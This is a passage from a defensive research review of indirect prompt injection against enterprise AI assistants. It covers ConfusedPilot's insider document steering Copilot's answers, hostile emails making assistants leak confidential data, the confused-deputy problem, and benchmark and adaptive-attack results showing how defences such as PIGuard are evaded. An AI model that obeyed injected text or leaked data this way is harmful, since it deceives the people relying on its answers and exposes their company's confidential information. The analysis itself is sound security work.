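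The criminals' aim also differs from that of most of the demonstrations. EchoLeak, ShadowLeak and the GitHub attack used the assistant to collect private data and leak it. The phishing emails need only a misleading summary that the employee acts on. The bunq test is the closest of the demonstrations to this. Limits on what Priya's assistant can send would do little against this kind of fraud. Barracuda's advice to require a person's approval for payments and changes to suppliers' details would help, provided that the person checks the change with the supplier and doesn't rely on the assistant's summary.

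### How common injections are on the web

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the largest count of injections outside the laboratory. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or roughly one page in 124,000. The pages came from 285 of 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), or one in 87,000.

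Two other search services brought the total to 15,387 injections, most of which had little to do with theft:

- 8,894 tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by making them produce garbage.
- 4,093 tried to stop AI systems from reusing personal information or copyrighted text.
- 3,096 tried to expose visitors that were really bots.
- 1,521 tried to improve the reputation of a person, product or website.
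- 13 tried to obtain data.

Another 2,632 had no clear purpose, and one injection can count towards several of these figures. In the Common Crawl sample, site operators had placed about 81% of the injections on their own sites. Many seem to be protests or defences against automated scraping, but they could still affect Priya. If her assistant opened such a page for an innocent reason and produced nonsense, NIST would call that an availability attack, whatever the site's owner intended.

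These totals are a minimum. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then reviewed the matches and rejected about half as tutorials, news stories and other false alarms. This method misses injections that use none of the phrases. It would probably have missed EchoLeak's email if someone had posted it on a website. The choice of phrases also affects another finding, that 99% of the injections try to override the model's task directly. Many of the phrases were ones for overriding a task, so the search was bound to find mostly that kind of injection.

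Google's *AI threats in the wild* (2026) used the same archive to look for change over time. Google searched for known phrases, had its Gemini model classify the matches, and had people review the results. The number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Two measurements are too few to establish a growth rate, and the archive's contents vary from one edition to the next. Google gives no absolute numbers, so the rise could be from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200.

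Google found few attempts to steal data, all of them crude, and no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. This fits with the 13 attempts that Khodayari and colleagues found, but the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because both studies searched Common Crawl for familiar phrases.

Both also cover only the public web, and Google notes that the archive leaves out most social media. The public web is just one of seven sources for Priya's company. An attacker who wants Northgate's contract has little reason to post a trap on a public website and wait for the right assistant to visit, because an email to Priya would reach her assistant directly. Nobody has published a comparable count for mailboxes, ticket systems or shared drives. OWASP's incident data can't substitute for one, since it includes only attacks that someone noticed and reported.

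Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections they found work, in 5,200 trials where 13 models summarised pages containing them. Smaller models complied up to 8% of the time when they received a page as plain text. When the input kept the page's structure, compliance fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%, presumably because a model can then tell a hidden comment from the main text. The injections were mass-produced rather than aimed at a particular assistant, so the rates for a targeted email could be much higher. Priya's company could ask its supplier whether the web connector strips out a page's structure before the model reads it.

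## Where the taxonomies leave gaps for assistants with many sources

A reviewer who uses a published taxonomy as a checklist for an assistant may miss any danger that has no category. The table shows how well five of the schemes cover six properties of assistants like Priya's. "Named" means that a category's definition covers the property. "Partly" means that a category covers only some cases, or that the text mentions the property without giving it a category. "Absent" means that neither label applies.

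| Property | OWASP lists | NIST | MITRE ATLAS | Promptware kill chain | Nine dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Outsiders or junior staff can write to internal sources | Partly: insiders as an origin of poisoned data | Partly: resource control | Partly: tool data poisoning (AML.T0099) | Partly: text waiting in a mailbox, document or chat | Named: trusted source |
| 2. Harm arises only when sources are combined | Partly: advice to review combined data | Partly: leaks from a connected source | Partly: data fetched by agent tools (AML.T0085) | Absent | Partly: multi-payload attacks |
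| 3. One assistant holds a user's rights across many systems | Named: Identity and Privilege Abuse (ASI03) | Partly: advice to assume that a model may leak what it can reach | Named: data fetched by agent tools (AML.T0085) | Partly: reconnaissance, lateral movement | Absent |
| 4. Text loses its origin | Partly: memory poisoning (ASI06), advice to tag data | Absent | Partly: memory poisoning (AML.T0080) | Partly: persistence | Partly: stored rules that return as trusted |
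| 5. False answers involve no forbidden action | Named: Misinformation (LLM07) | Named: integrity attacks | Partly: false information in tool data (AML.T0099) | Absent | Named: content-only manipulation |
| 6. Several organisations share responsibility | Partly: Supply Chain (LLM04) | Partly: measures for developers and deployers | Absent | Absent | Partly: reporting duties for developers and authors of defences |

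Only six of the 30 cells are marked "named", and no scheme has that mark for harm from combined sources, loss of origin or shared responsibility. "Absent" is the least certain mark, because a passing mention in a long document may have been missed. The OWASP column uses the 2025 wording of the retrieval entry, and the 2026 wording may cover more.

The table omits PIAtlas, which would be "absent" in every row because Damianakis and Psounis deliberately leave delivery and goals out of it. They even label each turn of a multi-turn attack separately. The table also omits Microsoft's taxonomy of agent failures because it lists ways a system can fail with or without an attacker. But it includes incorrect permissions and loss of data provenance, so it would do better than most on the third and fourth properties.

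These gaps are inferences from comparing texts. Few published authors say a taxonomy omits something, apart from Damianakis and Psounis, who say it of the main standards, and Chang and colleagues, who say it of their own nine dimensions. Most of the other work on these properties describes a danger in assistants, or a weakness in defences, without mentioning taxonomies. *A Layered Risk and Controls Framework for Prompt Injection* comes closer to such a criticism, arguing that practitioners often treat injection as a problem to be solved by a filter at the edge of the model, and so underestimate the risk to companies. It splits the path of a request through an enterprise tool into ten layers, each with its own threats and controls, but its examples are coding assistants.

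### Internal sources that other people can write to

A company that trusts its shared drive, as Priya's does, makes every employee a trusted author.

*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo et al., 2024) tested what an untrustworthy employee could do to the answers that Microsoft 365 Copilot gave to colleagues. In its fictional company, a regional manager wrote an accurate sales report, a director asked Copilot about sales, and a saleswoman wanted to mislead the director. All she could do was save a document where the director and Copilot could read it.

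A false sales report by itself failed because Copilot gave the director both versions with a link to each, so he could see that they conflicted. The attack worked when the false report also contained instructions for Copilot. Depending on the instructions, Copilot answered only from the false report, left out its citation, or declined to answer questions on the subject. When the researchers tried each attack separately, answers changed between 74 seconds and about 12 minutes after they created the document, so a weekly review of shared files would come far too late to prevent this.

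RoyChowdhury and colleagues observed that vendors were concentrating on outside attackers and that few analyses covered insiders. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* has since listed insiders as one origin of poisoned data, and it cites *ConfusedPilot*. But it advises accepting data "only from trusted and verified sources", and the saleswoman would count as one because she is an employee using her own account.

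Chang and colleagues' "trusted source" label covers her document. But the label has only two values, so a company that trusts its staff gives her report and the manager's the same one. A reviewer who relied on it would know that trusted sources can carry injections, but not which of them have hundreds of possible authors. The inventory records this in its column for who can write to each source.

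### Harm that arises only from a combination

The six pairs in Priya's inventory are one form of this problem. Multi-payload attacks, in which the agent combines the payloads, are another. Chang and colleagues contrast these attacks with "mosaic prompts", where a malicious user collects harmless-looking answers in separate conversations and combines them outside the system.

An assistant can also cause harm by combining sources that contain no injected text. Suppose a colleague of Priya's is allowed to see meeting titles in a shared calendar, next year's desk plan and a list of withdrawn job adverts. None of these is secret, but an assistant that reads all three might reveal, in answer to an innocent question about the team's plans, that the company intends to close an office.

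*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of attacks and defences for systems that retrieve documents, warns that models can infer sensitive information from fragments that seem harmless, or get around permissions on individual documents by combining several. It concludes that checking the user's identity before retrieval is no longer enough, and describes newer systems that check permissions again for each person or thing mentioned before the text reaches the model.

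*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) likewise treats access to retrieved knowledge and what someone can infer from it as one layer of protection. One of the defences it lists, Retrieval Pivot, checks authorisation at every step as a search moves from one linked record to the next. This stops a search from reaching forbidden records, but it wouldn't help with the office closure, because the colleague is allowed to read each of the three sources.

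A reviewer who approves sources one at a time would find nothing wrong with any of them. OWASP's retrieval entry recommends thoroughly reviewing the combined dataset when a company merges data from different sources. That works for a fixed collection, but Priya's assistant retrieves a different set of passages for each question, so there is no fixed combination to review.

### The confused deputy

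The computer scientist Norm Hardy described the confused deputy in 1988. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells his example of a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held a file of billing records. A user who had no permission to change that file told the compiler to save its debugging output under the file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

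*Proof-of-Continuity* defines the problem formally. Let U be a user, D a deputy, and (o, r) the privilege of doing r to an object o. Then D is a confused deputy if:

1. U doesn't have the privilege (o, r).
2. D has it.
3. U sends D a request.
4. D does r to o as a consequence of that request.

For an assistant, the result depends on who counts as U. Siu and colleagues take U to be the logged-in person. In their example, an employee without access to the HR database asks an agent to show everyone's salary, and the agent answers because it has access. Priya's assistant avoids this problem because every connector uses her permissions.

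Now let U be the buyer at Northgate, and suppose the buyer's email contains a hostile instruction to look something up in the internal chat. The buyer can't read the chat, the assistant can through Priya's access, the email works as a request, and the assistant carries it out. All four conditions hold, but every permission check passes because the connector checks only Priya's access, which is valid. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026), a study of identity and authorisation in multi-agent systems, describes this version of the problem: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

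A reviewer who asks whether the assistant respects users' permissions will correctly be told that it does. That rules out the salary case but not the email case. David C has the email case in mind when he calls LLMs inherently confusable in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways agents differ from the compiler. An agent's decision depends on its prompt and is partly random. Its authority comes through a chain of people, companies and programs. The hostile request arrives inside a document or email, where no permission system recognises it as a request.

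Before the company had an assistant, an outsider could email Priya, but she was the only link between her mailbox and the finance database, and she would probably have ignored an odd request. The assistant also links the two, and it is easier to fool than she is.

RoyChowdhury and colleagues named their attack after the confused deputy. The saleswoman had no rights over the director's other documents, but she could stop Copilot from using them in its answers to him. In one comparison, the attack still worked when the attacker could open only half of the related genuine documents, though it took longer to affect Copilot's answers (587 seconds instead of 336).

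Overly loose permissions make matters worse. RoyChowdhury and colleagues say that mistakes in access settings are very common in companies with thousands of employees. A file accidentally shared with the whole company may go unread for years if nobody knows it exists, but a search assistant can bring it up in an answer. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, by a Microsoft team (Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues, 2025), cites a November 2024 news story that Copilot customers had discovered it could let them read HR documents and chief executives' emails.

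### What studies of access control add

The salary case has a fairly good solution. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting retrieval systems, finds that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. It reports a test by Budigi and Sirigiri in which making the database engine check permissions on each row cut leaks between customers from 0.2% to zero over 1,000 queries. That result alone is weak evidence, because if 0.2% means two queries in a thousand, a system that still leaked at that rate would show no leaks in about one such test out of seven. The mechanism is a better reason for confidence, since text that the database never releases can't reach the model.

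Checks that rely on a model's judgement do worse. The same survey reports that the recall of filters for confidential company material fell to about 74% when users didn't name the project they were asking about. *ARBITER* (2025) uses language models to decide whether a person's role allows access to a document, and was 85% accurate on artificial data. If its errors were independent, the chance of at least one wrong decision in five would be 1 − 0.85⁵ ≈ 56%. *ARBITER* acknowledges that such a system does not yet perform well enough for use.

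However, *Protection Is Not One Event* points out that preventing all unauthorised retrieval does not address what happens when the user is authorised. In the case of the hostile email, the user is authorised.

Bhatt and colleagues describe an email assistant that drafts a reply to an outside sender. The sender's message leads the assistant to look up a confidential figure in the user's mailbox and put it in the draft, disguised as an ordinary detail. The user reads the draft, sees nothing wrong and approves it. Bhatt and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably prevent this, because a manager might legitimately ask for the same figure in the same words. The two requests differ in who asked and who will receive the answer.

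They propose that an assistant check the permissions of everyone involved before any retrieved text enters the context. When the assistant drafts a reply, the user and every recipient, including anyone copied, must be allowed to read each passage. If a passage fails this check, the assistant either asks the user for explicit consent or leaves the passage out.

If Priya asks for an email telling the buyer the new delivery date, this rule excludes the warehouse's chat message, so the draft may lack the date unless she agrees to the message's use. Costa and colleagues' information-flow system compares the same groups of readers, but only when the assistant is about to send. Either check would stop the disguised figure, because neither depends on recognising it. Bhatt and colleagues' rule at least gives Priya a draft she can send. It also makes her decision easier, because she has to judge whether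 the buyer may see information from the warehouse chat rather than whether a finished email conceals something.

The rule protects only confidentiality. The saleswoman's false report would pass because she shared it with everyone. The rule also depends on accurate permission lists, which Bhatt and colleagues note can be wrong. They don't measure how often the rule would exclude information a reply needs, which could happen often when the recipient works for another company.

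Microsoft does apply the principle to models that a company trains on its own documents, since such a model can reveal the documents' contents to anyone who uses it. Bhatt and colleagues therefore allow a person to use the model only if that person may read every document in its training set. Their method for choosing suitable groups of documents and people is part of Microsoft's Copilot Tuning.

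### How text loses its origin

A defence that treats untrusted text differently needs to know which text is untrusted, and an assistant can lose that information at several points. Retrieval systems cut files into short passages, and a passage may arrive in the context without its author or the rest of the document. A summary may merge a stranger's sentence with a colleague's. If the assistant saves that summary as a note, the inventory labels it "trusted" because it counts as memory.

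The company would then approve a rule such as "untrusted text can't trigger a payment" without checking that text keeps its "untrusted" label when it is summarised and saved. Even partial loss can matter, since *Protection Is Not One Event* reports that some defences for retrieval from linked records became vulnerable when researchers randomly corrupted 5% to 10% of the documents' labels.

Chang and colleagues come closest to naming this property with their agent-modifying category. That category covers instructions meant to change what the agent stores, but not an ordinary summary that drops the author's name within a single session, or a false statement that the assistant saves as fact without being instructed to.

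MITRE ATLAS and the kill chain record that hostile text persists, which is different from recording that it has lost its origin. A company can find and delete a note that has persisted for months if its origin is still attached, but cleaning up is difficult once the link to the original ticket is lost.

Deleting the source doesn't always remove its influence immediately either. RoyChowdhury and colleagues found that Copilot kept using a malicious document for about 42 seconds after they deleted it, and an ordinary one for about 164 seconds. When they removed the text but kept the document, the delays were 74 and 183 seconds. The delays occurred because Copilot searched an index of the files that it updated only at intervals. These figures describe Copilot in 2024. The influence of a deleted document expires on its own, unlike that of a saved note, but even a short lag could expose a file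 that someone shared by mistake and quickly withdrew.

OWASP's retrieval entry recommends detailed, immutable retrieval logs. These would help Priya's company if each saved note also recorded which passages were in the context when the assistant wrote it. Without that record, an investigator who finds a hostile ticket would have to read every note saved since the ticket arrived.

### False answers that break no rule

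The schemes cover this property best. OWASP's lists, NIST's taxonomy and the nine dimensions each have a label for the saleswoman's false report.

Such an answer is harder to find because there is no event to detect. In the *ConfusedPilot* case, the director was allowed to ask, Copilot was allowed to read the document, and the saleswoman was allowed to save it. No data left the company. A review that tests only what an assistant sends and changes would pass Copilot, even though the director might close a profitable sales region because of its answer.

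In the failed version of the attack, Copilot's answer alerted the director because it showed both the false report and a second, accurate one. If only one document covers a subject, nothing contradicts a false statement in it, and the attacker doesn't need to inject an instruction. In its review, Priya's company could therefore check which important facts, such as delivery dates and bank details, the assistant takes from a single source.

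OWASP's retrieval entry treats contradictions between sources as errors, but they are also useful evidence for someone trying to notice a false answer. An assistant that silently resolves them to give a cleaner answer removes that evidence. Whether a false document without instructions counts as prompt injection depends partly on the definition. Under the one used here it doesn't, so a company that tests only for prompt injection will miss such documents.

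### Responsibility split among several organisations

At least four parties affect the safety of an assistant like Priya's. The model developer trains the model to resist injected instructions. The application's vendor assembles the context and decides how to display answers. Whoever runs a connector decides which fields and permission labels to pass on. The customer decides which connectors to switch on and who may write to each source.

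*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* traces a failure through a chain of agents. A user authorises an agent to summarise invoices from an inbox, and one message contains text that requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a second agent that handles finance, without specifying that the user authorised only reading. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify the caller, but it can't detect that text in an email prompted the call.

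If separate companies run these parts, each can show that its own checks worked. The payment service authenticated its caller, the finance agent obeyed an agent it was meant to obey, and the model's maker never promised perfect resistance to injection. The first agent dropped the limit, but possibly because the connection between the agents had no field for it. A reviewer who sends each supplier a security questionnaire could get good answers from all of them, because nobody asked what happens to limits and labels at each handover.

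Several recent papers propose ways to track authority along the chain. *Delegation Without Trust* would require cryptographic proof that each step's authority goes back to a person who granted it. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) reviews research on assistants that affect people other than their users. It sets out three questions: whom the assistant represents, whether an instruction is valid for that person, and whether the resulting action stays within what that person authorised. Keeping these relationships clear as more people and agents join a task remains future work.

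An agent can also keep its authority for longer than it should. *DelegateGuard* (2026) describes an agent that keeps a working access token after the user has cancelled the task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that work across organisations, says that withdrawing a permission during a long task must interrupt the agents, because a check at the start isn't enough. It adds that developers generally don't train models to question the authority behind an instruction. If Priya lost her access to the finance database at noon, her company would need to know which supplier has to stop a task that began at eleven.

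These papers are about agents' authority and don't criticise the taxonomies, so the gap in the table is again an inference. NIST (2025) arranges its measures against direct attacks by stage of a model's life, and tells deployers to assume that a model with access to sensitive data may leak it. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the NCSC wants designers, builders and operators to accept that LLMs are confusable. Neither source assigns any responsibility to the owner of a connector. OWASP's Supply Chain entry covers compromised components from other companies, but the invoice case involved no compromised component.

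The division also affects investigations. David C recommends logging enough to spot suspicious activity, possibly including everything the model reads and writes, and says that failed tool calls may be a sign that an attacker is still refining an attack. With a hosted assistant, the vendor may hold the model's logs while the customer holds the mail server's, in which case neither could reconstruct an attack alone.

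### Whether existing entries already cover these cases

One reply is that a single category need not describe a multi-source attack, because an analyst can apply several at once. OWASP encourages this. OWASP (2026) says that its current LLM list maps risks to NIST, MITRE ATLAS, CWE and the agentic list, and in September it published a separate guide to matching the frameworks. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas* already matches its section on retrieval and memory to at least four OWASP entries, though it is a personal website and so only weak evidence of practice.

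The reply holds for a user's access rights and for false answers, because more than one scheme has suitable entries for each. It mostly holds for internal sources too, if the reviewer combines Chang and colleagues' trusted-source label with OWASP's warning about insiders.

A list of risk categories doesn't capture harm from combined sources, because it doesn't show whether two risks arise in the same context. Suppose another company has two separate assistants, one that reads customers' tickets and one that answers questions from the finance database. A review would record Prompt Injection for the first and Sensitive Information Disclosure for the second. A review of Priya's company would record the same two entries, but only her assistant can read a hostile ticket and a confidential payment in the same context. Costa and colleagues' combined label, untrusted and secret, distinguishes the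 two companies. OpenAI's advice to review an agent's capabilities in combination does too, so the gap is in the lists of categories and not in all published guidance.

Loss of origin is harder still to cover by combining entries. An analyst has to know where text came from to label an attack as indirect or its source as untrusted, and adding categories can't restore that information once a summary has dropped it. Where responsibility is shared, adding entries may even do harm, because each supplier can assume that another is handling a given entry.

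Another reply is that a ranked list isn't meant to be complete. This is right for OWASP. Coker reports that its list is designed to help people improve their security and set priorities, and a list of ten must leave things out. The reply is a weaker defence of NIST's taxonomy, which is supposed to provide a common vocabulary, because people will find it hard to agree on a standard for a problem they have no word for. It also doesn't protect a customer whose supplier questionnaire covers only LLM01 to LLM10, but that is a fault in the questionnaire, which the customer can fix without waiting for a new edition of the list.

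Priya's company could keep the OWASP or ATLAS label for each finding and record four more facts beside it: who could have written the text, what else was in the context, whether the source label survived each step, and which organisation must fix the problem. This may work better than adding new categories, because a category for every combination of sources would be unmanageable and the right combinations differ from company to company.

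## What tests cover and what they show about defences

Priya's company can use an inventory and a taxonomy to identify which attacks to worry about, but it needs tests to find out how often those attacks would work. A supplier will probably cite a low attack success rate on a benchmark, a standard set of tasks and attacks. To interpret that rate, the company has to know what counted as an attempt, which kinds of attack the set contained, and how many ordinary tasks the assistant still completed.

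### How a benchmark works

Researchers often test defences for agents on AgentDojo. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built simulated environments for office work, team chat, travel booking and banking. A test case runs as follows:

1. The benchmark loads an environment full of made-up data, such as an inbox, a calendar and a cloud drive.
2. It inserts the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it, such as in the body of an email.
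3. It gives the agent an ordinary task, such as counting the user's appointments on a certain day. The agent decides which tools to call and may read the planted text along the way.
4. When the agent stops, ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the state of the environment. One check looks for what the user asked for, and another for what the attacker wanted.

Code does the checking because text that hijacks the agent could also hijack a language model acting as judge.

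The benchmark pairs every user task with every attack goal in the same environment. Across the four environments of the first version, that gave 40 × 6 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 + 16 × 9 = 629 cases. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) gives the current total as over 900. According to Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a page in a UK government library of AI tests, the US AI Safety Institute extended the benchmark for a joint exercise with its UK counterpart. Chang and colleagues labelled 949 cases, 320 more than in the first version, and all the additional cases come from eight new attack goals in the office environment.

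Debenedetti and colleagues report three measures:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of attacked cases in which the agent completes the user's task correctly and without any harmful side effect.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attacked cases in which the attacker's goal is met.

An assistant that refuses every request has an attack success rate of 0%, so the rate means little without one of the utility figures. Definitions of utility also differ. Chang and colleagues count the user's task as completed even if the attack succeeded in the same run, so their figures can be higher than those under the original definition.

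In 2024, the best models solved fewer than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack, and fewer than 25% of attacks succeeded against the best-performing agents. More capable models were easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed at the attacker's task too.

The attack that comes with the benchmark rarely succeeds against newer models. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that it succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time with no defence. With any defence added to that model, the attack's success rate would also be close to zero, whether or not the defence worked.

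### Why the number of attempts matters

A success rate can also be a share of attempts, which gives a much lower number than a share of cases if attackers try repeatedly. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition that measured success this way. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest success rate, at 0.5% of attempts.

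An attacker who can send one email can usually send 200. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 63%.

This calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever the results of the others. The competition's results suggest that the chances were far from equal. Claude Opus 4.5 received about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios, an average of roughly 324 each. If attempts had been spread evenly and each had a 0.5% chance of success, about 30 scenarios should have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants chose which scenarios to attack, which explains some of the gap, but some scenarios were probably also much harder than others. The 63% figure would then be too low for scenarios that are easier to attack and too high for harder ones.

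VentureBeat reports a similar pattern from the system card (the developer's published test results) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. Within 200 attempts, the success rate rose to 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, the rate without safeguards would have reached 79% after eight attempts. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded, which is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.5% per attempt if the attempts were independent.

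A supplier should therefore report how attack success grows with the number of attempts, separately for each kind of task. Priya's company should also ask whether the testers could revise an attack after seeing it fail. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, so one failure is weak evidence that a text is harmless.

### Which attacks the benchmarks contain

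Chang and colleagues applied their nine dimensions to nine benchmarks, including AgentDojo. Most of the attacks were visible, unconditional, in plain language and complete in a single text, and didn't try to change the agent's memory. Attacks with the opposite properties came mainly from a few specialised benchmarks. One of these, DualView, is the first to focus on whether the system trusts the source of the text. AgentDojo doesn't specify this, so a good score on it is no direct evidence of protection against hostile text in the shared drive that Priya's company trusts.

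Chang and colleagues also checked which properties occur together. Nine dimensions make 36 pairs, and each pair has four combinations of categories, which gives 144 combinations. The benchmarks left 19 of these (13%) untested.

Most of the untested combinations consist only of less common categories, such as hidden text, conditional instructions and changes to memory. Of the 36 combinations of this kind, 15 were untested (42%), compared with four of the other 108 (4%). A combination counts as tested if it occurs in any of the nine benchmarks, so a company that relies on one benchmark will have many more gaps. Combinations of three or more properties are probably less well covered than pairs.

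Testers can fill some gaps easily, for example by encoding the text of existing attacks without changing the tasks. Attacks on memory are harder to add because the simulated agent needs a memory, and attacks split over several texts also usually require changes to the benchmark.

A larger benchmark doesn't necessarily contain more varied attacks. Damianakis and Psounis count a benchmark as covering one of their six construction classes if the class appears in at least 5% of its attack templates. Agent Security Bench has 2,000 labelled templates and covers two classes, while a set of 20 from Greshake and colleagues covers all six. The agent benchmarks that researchers commonly use to test defences cover two to four. AgentDojo covers four, but only about three of its 36 templates use the fourth, Obfuscation. None of these agent benchmarks has a template for Scenario Framing, which tries to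 change the role or world in which the model judges a request.

People attacking a live defence wrote rather different texts from those in ordinary benchmarks. In the LLMail-Inject competition, participants attacked a simulated email assistant with several defences, including classifiers and a language model acting as judge. Damianakis and Psounis compared 4,000 of the competition's templates with 4,663 from ordinary benchmarks.

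| Construction class | Ordinary benchmarks | LLMail-Inject |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction Manipulation | 99% | 99% |
| Structural Spoofing | 35% | 76% |
| Obfuscation | 5% | 69% |
| Social Engineering | 29% | 67% |
| Scenario Framing | 14% | 4% |
| Output Coercion | 8% | 12% |

Damianakis and Psounis conclude that benchmarks underrepresent the methods adaptive attackers prefer. This seems right for Obfuscation, where the difference is very large. But the table shows which methods participants tried, not which ones worked. Only about 2% of distinct submissions to LLMail-Inject and a similar competition achieved their goal. LLMail-Inject also involved a single email assistant, so attackers might prefer other methods against a system that reads tickets and payment records.

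Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark publish the percentage of its texts in each class and include attacks by people who could adapt to a defence. The percentages would let a buyer see what a benchmark omits without labelling thousands of texts.

### What each family of defences addresses

The table shows what the main families of defences are designed to stop and where they tend to fail. It draws on the two taxonomies, and some entries are inferences from how a defence works.

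| Defence family | What it can stop | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Input detectors | Texts that look like instructions | Split or encoded instructions, and ones on the same topic as the task |
| Training to rank instructions | Commands from channels with little authority | Text that imitates a channel with more authority; false facts |
| Separating planning from data | Added, removed or reordered actions | False content in an action or answer that the plan allows |
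| Information-flow control | Actions caused by untrusted text; leaks to people who may not read the data | Hostile text from trusted sources, including memory |
| Checks on memory writes | Lasting changes to what the agent stores | Attacks that finish within one session |
| Limits on access and outgoing data | Theft and unauthorised changes, whatever the wording | False answers; misuse of tools that stay available |
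| Human approval | Harmful actions that the person recognises | Plausible false details and anything the approval screen omits |

CaMeL is the best-known system that separates planning from data. Suppose Priya asks her assistant to email Northgate's buyer the new delivery date. One model receives only her request and plans the steps: find the ticket, extract the date and send the email. Another model, which can't call tools, reads the ticket and returns the date. Before the email is sent, a policy checks where its contents and recipient came from, so CaMeL also uses a form of information-flow control.

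With CaMeL, a hostile line in the ticket can't add a step, because the planning model never reads it, but the line might still change the date. CaMeL also struggles when the plan depends on the data. If Priya asks the assistant to do whatever the ticket requires, the planning model can't list the steps in advance.

Detectors can also remove text that the agent needs. Ma and colleagues found that, when there was no attack, two detectors, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the share of tasks completed by a quarter to a half on every model tested.

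### The 40-case comparison

Chang and colleagues tested several of these defences on 40 cases from AgentDojo's office environment and on 40 variants. Each variant combined three of the less common properties: it was conditional, on the same topic as the user's task, and aimed at the content of an action or answer rather than the choice of actions.

The main model, GPT-5.6-Luna, completed every user task in the original cases, and no attack succeeded even without a defence. A supplier that tested only these cases could have reported a perfect score, but seven of the 40 attacks (17.5%) succeeded in the new cases.

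The comparison included three defences besides CaMeL. MELON runs the agent again with the user's task masked and looks for behaviour suspiciously similar to the original run. The DeBERTa detector is a small classifier. PromptArmor, which shares its name with the security firm that disclosed the Slack AI attack, uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions. The table gives results for the new cases, including results for an older model, Llama 3.3 70B.

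| Defence | Attack success rate, GPT-5.6-Luna | Attack success rate, Llama 3.3 70B | Utility under attack, Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | 25% | 35% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 2.5% | 25% |
| MELON | 20% | 20% | 35% |
| DeBERTa detector | 7.5% | 12.5% | 22.5% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 5% | 35% |

CaMeL let through the fewest attacks on both models, but GPT-5.6-Luna completed only 27.5% of user tasks with it, compared with 40% with the DeBERTa detector and 90% with PromptArmor. The pattern was similar with GPT-4o mini. Without a defence, attacks on that model succeeded in 0% of the original cases and 45% of the new ones. CaMeL reduced the 45% to 5%, with 32.5% of user tasks completed, and PromptArmor reduced it to 12.5%, with 75% completed.

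Chang and colleagues also tested Meta SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injections. No attacks succeeded against it on the original cases and seven succeeded on the new ones, the same as for GPT-5.6-Luna without a defence.

MELON let through eight attacks, compared with seven with no defence. This fits the prediction that a trial run with a different task can miss a conditional instruction, but a difference of one case is too small to be meaningful. One of 40 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 13%. PromptArmor let through three, so the comparison can't establish that CaMeL is safer. The evidence for a difference in utility is much stronger, since CaMeL completed 11 tasks and PromptArmor completed 36.

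Each configuration ran only once per case. The new cases can also differ from the originals in their user tasks, attack goals and success criteria, so the three properties may not explain the whole rise in successful attacks. Chang and colleagues present the comparison as descriptive. It is good evidence that a score of zero can depend on which cases are chosen, but it doesn't reliably rank defences.

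### Tests that adapt to the defence

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against both AgentDojo's fixed attack and an automated attacker that adapts. The attacker doesn't know which defence it faces and learns only whether its attempts succeed. These are some of the results with GPT-4o mini:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | Detects injections | 0.0% | 28.0% |
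| ProtectAI | Detects injections | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions to the user's task | 2.6% | 6.4% |

The fixed test was badly misleading about how well PIGuard protects GPT-4o mini. That model is old and fairly weak, so the absolute rates probably don't apply to current ones. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the adaptive attack raised the attack success rate against PIGuard only from 0% to 4.6%.

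CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced benign utility the most on four of the five models. Progent and ROPE, which also restrict what the agent may do, reduced it by at most seven percentage points. Members of the testing team also worked on PIGuard, DRIFT and ROPE, so they had an interest in the outcome. ROPE did well, but the team also reported PIGuard's failure prominently, which makes favouritism a less likely explanation for ROPE's result.

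The wording of the user's request had a large effect. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much each leaves to outside content:

- **Fully specified:** the user gives the action and all its details.
- **Open parameters:** the user names the action, but the agent has to look up details such as the amount.
- **Open action:** the user asks the agent to do whatever some outside text requires.

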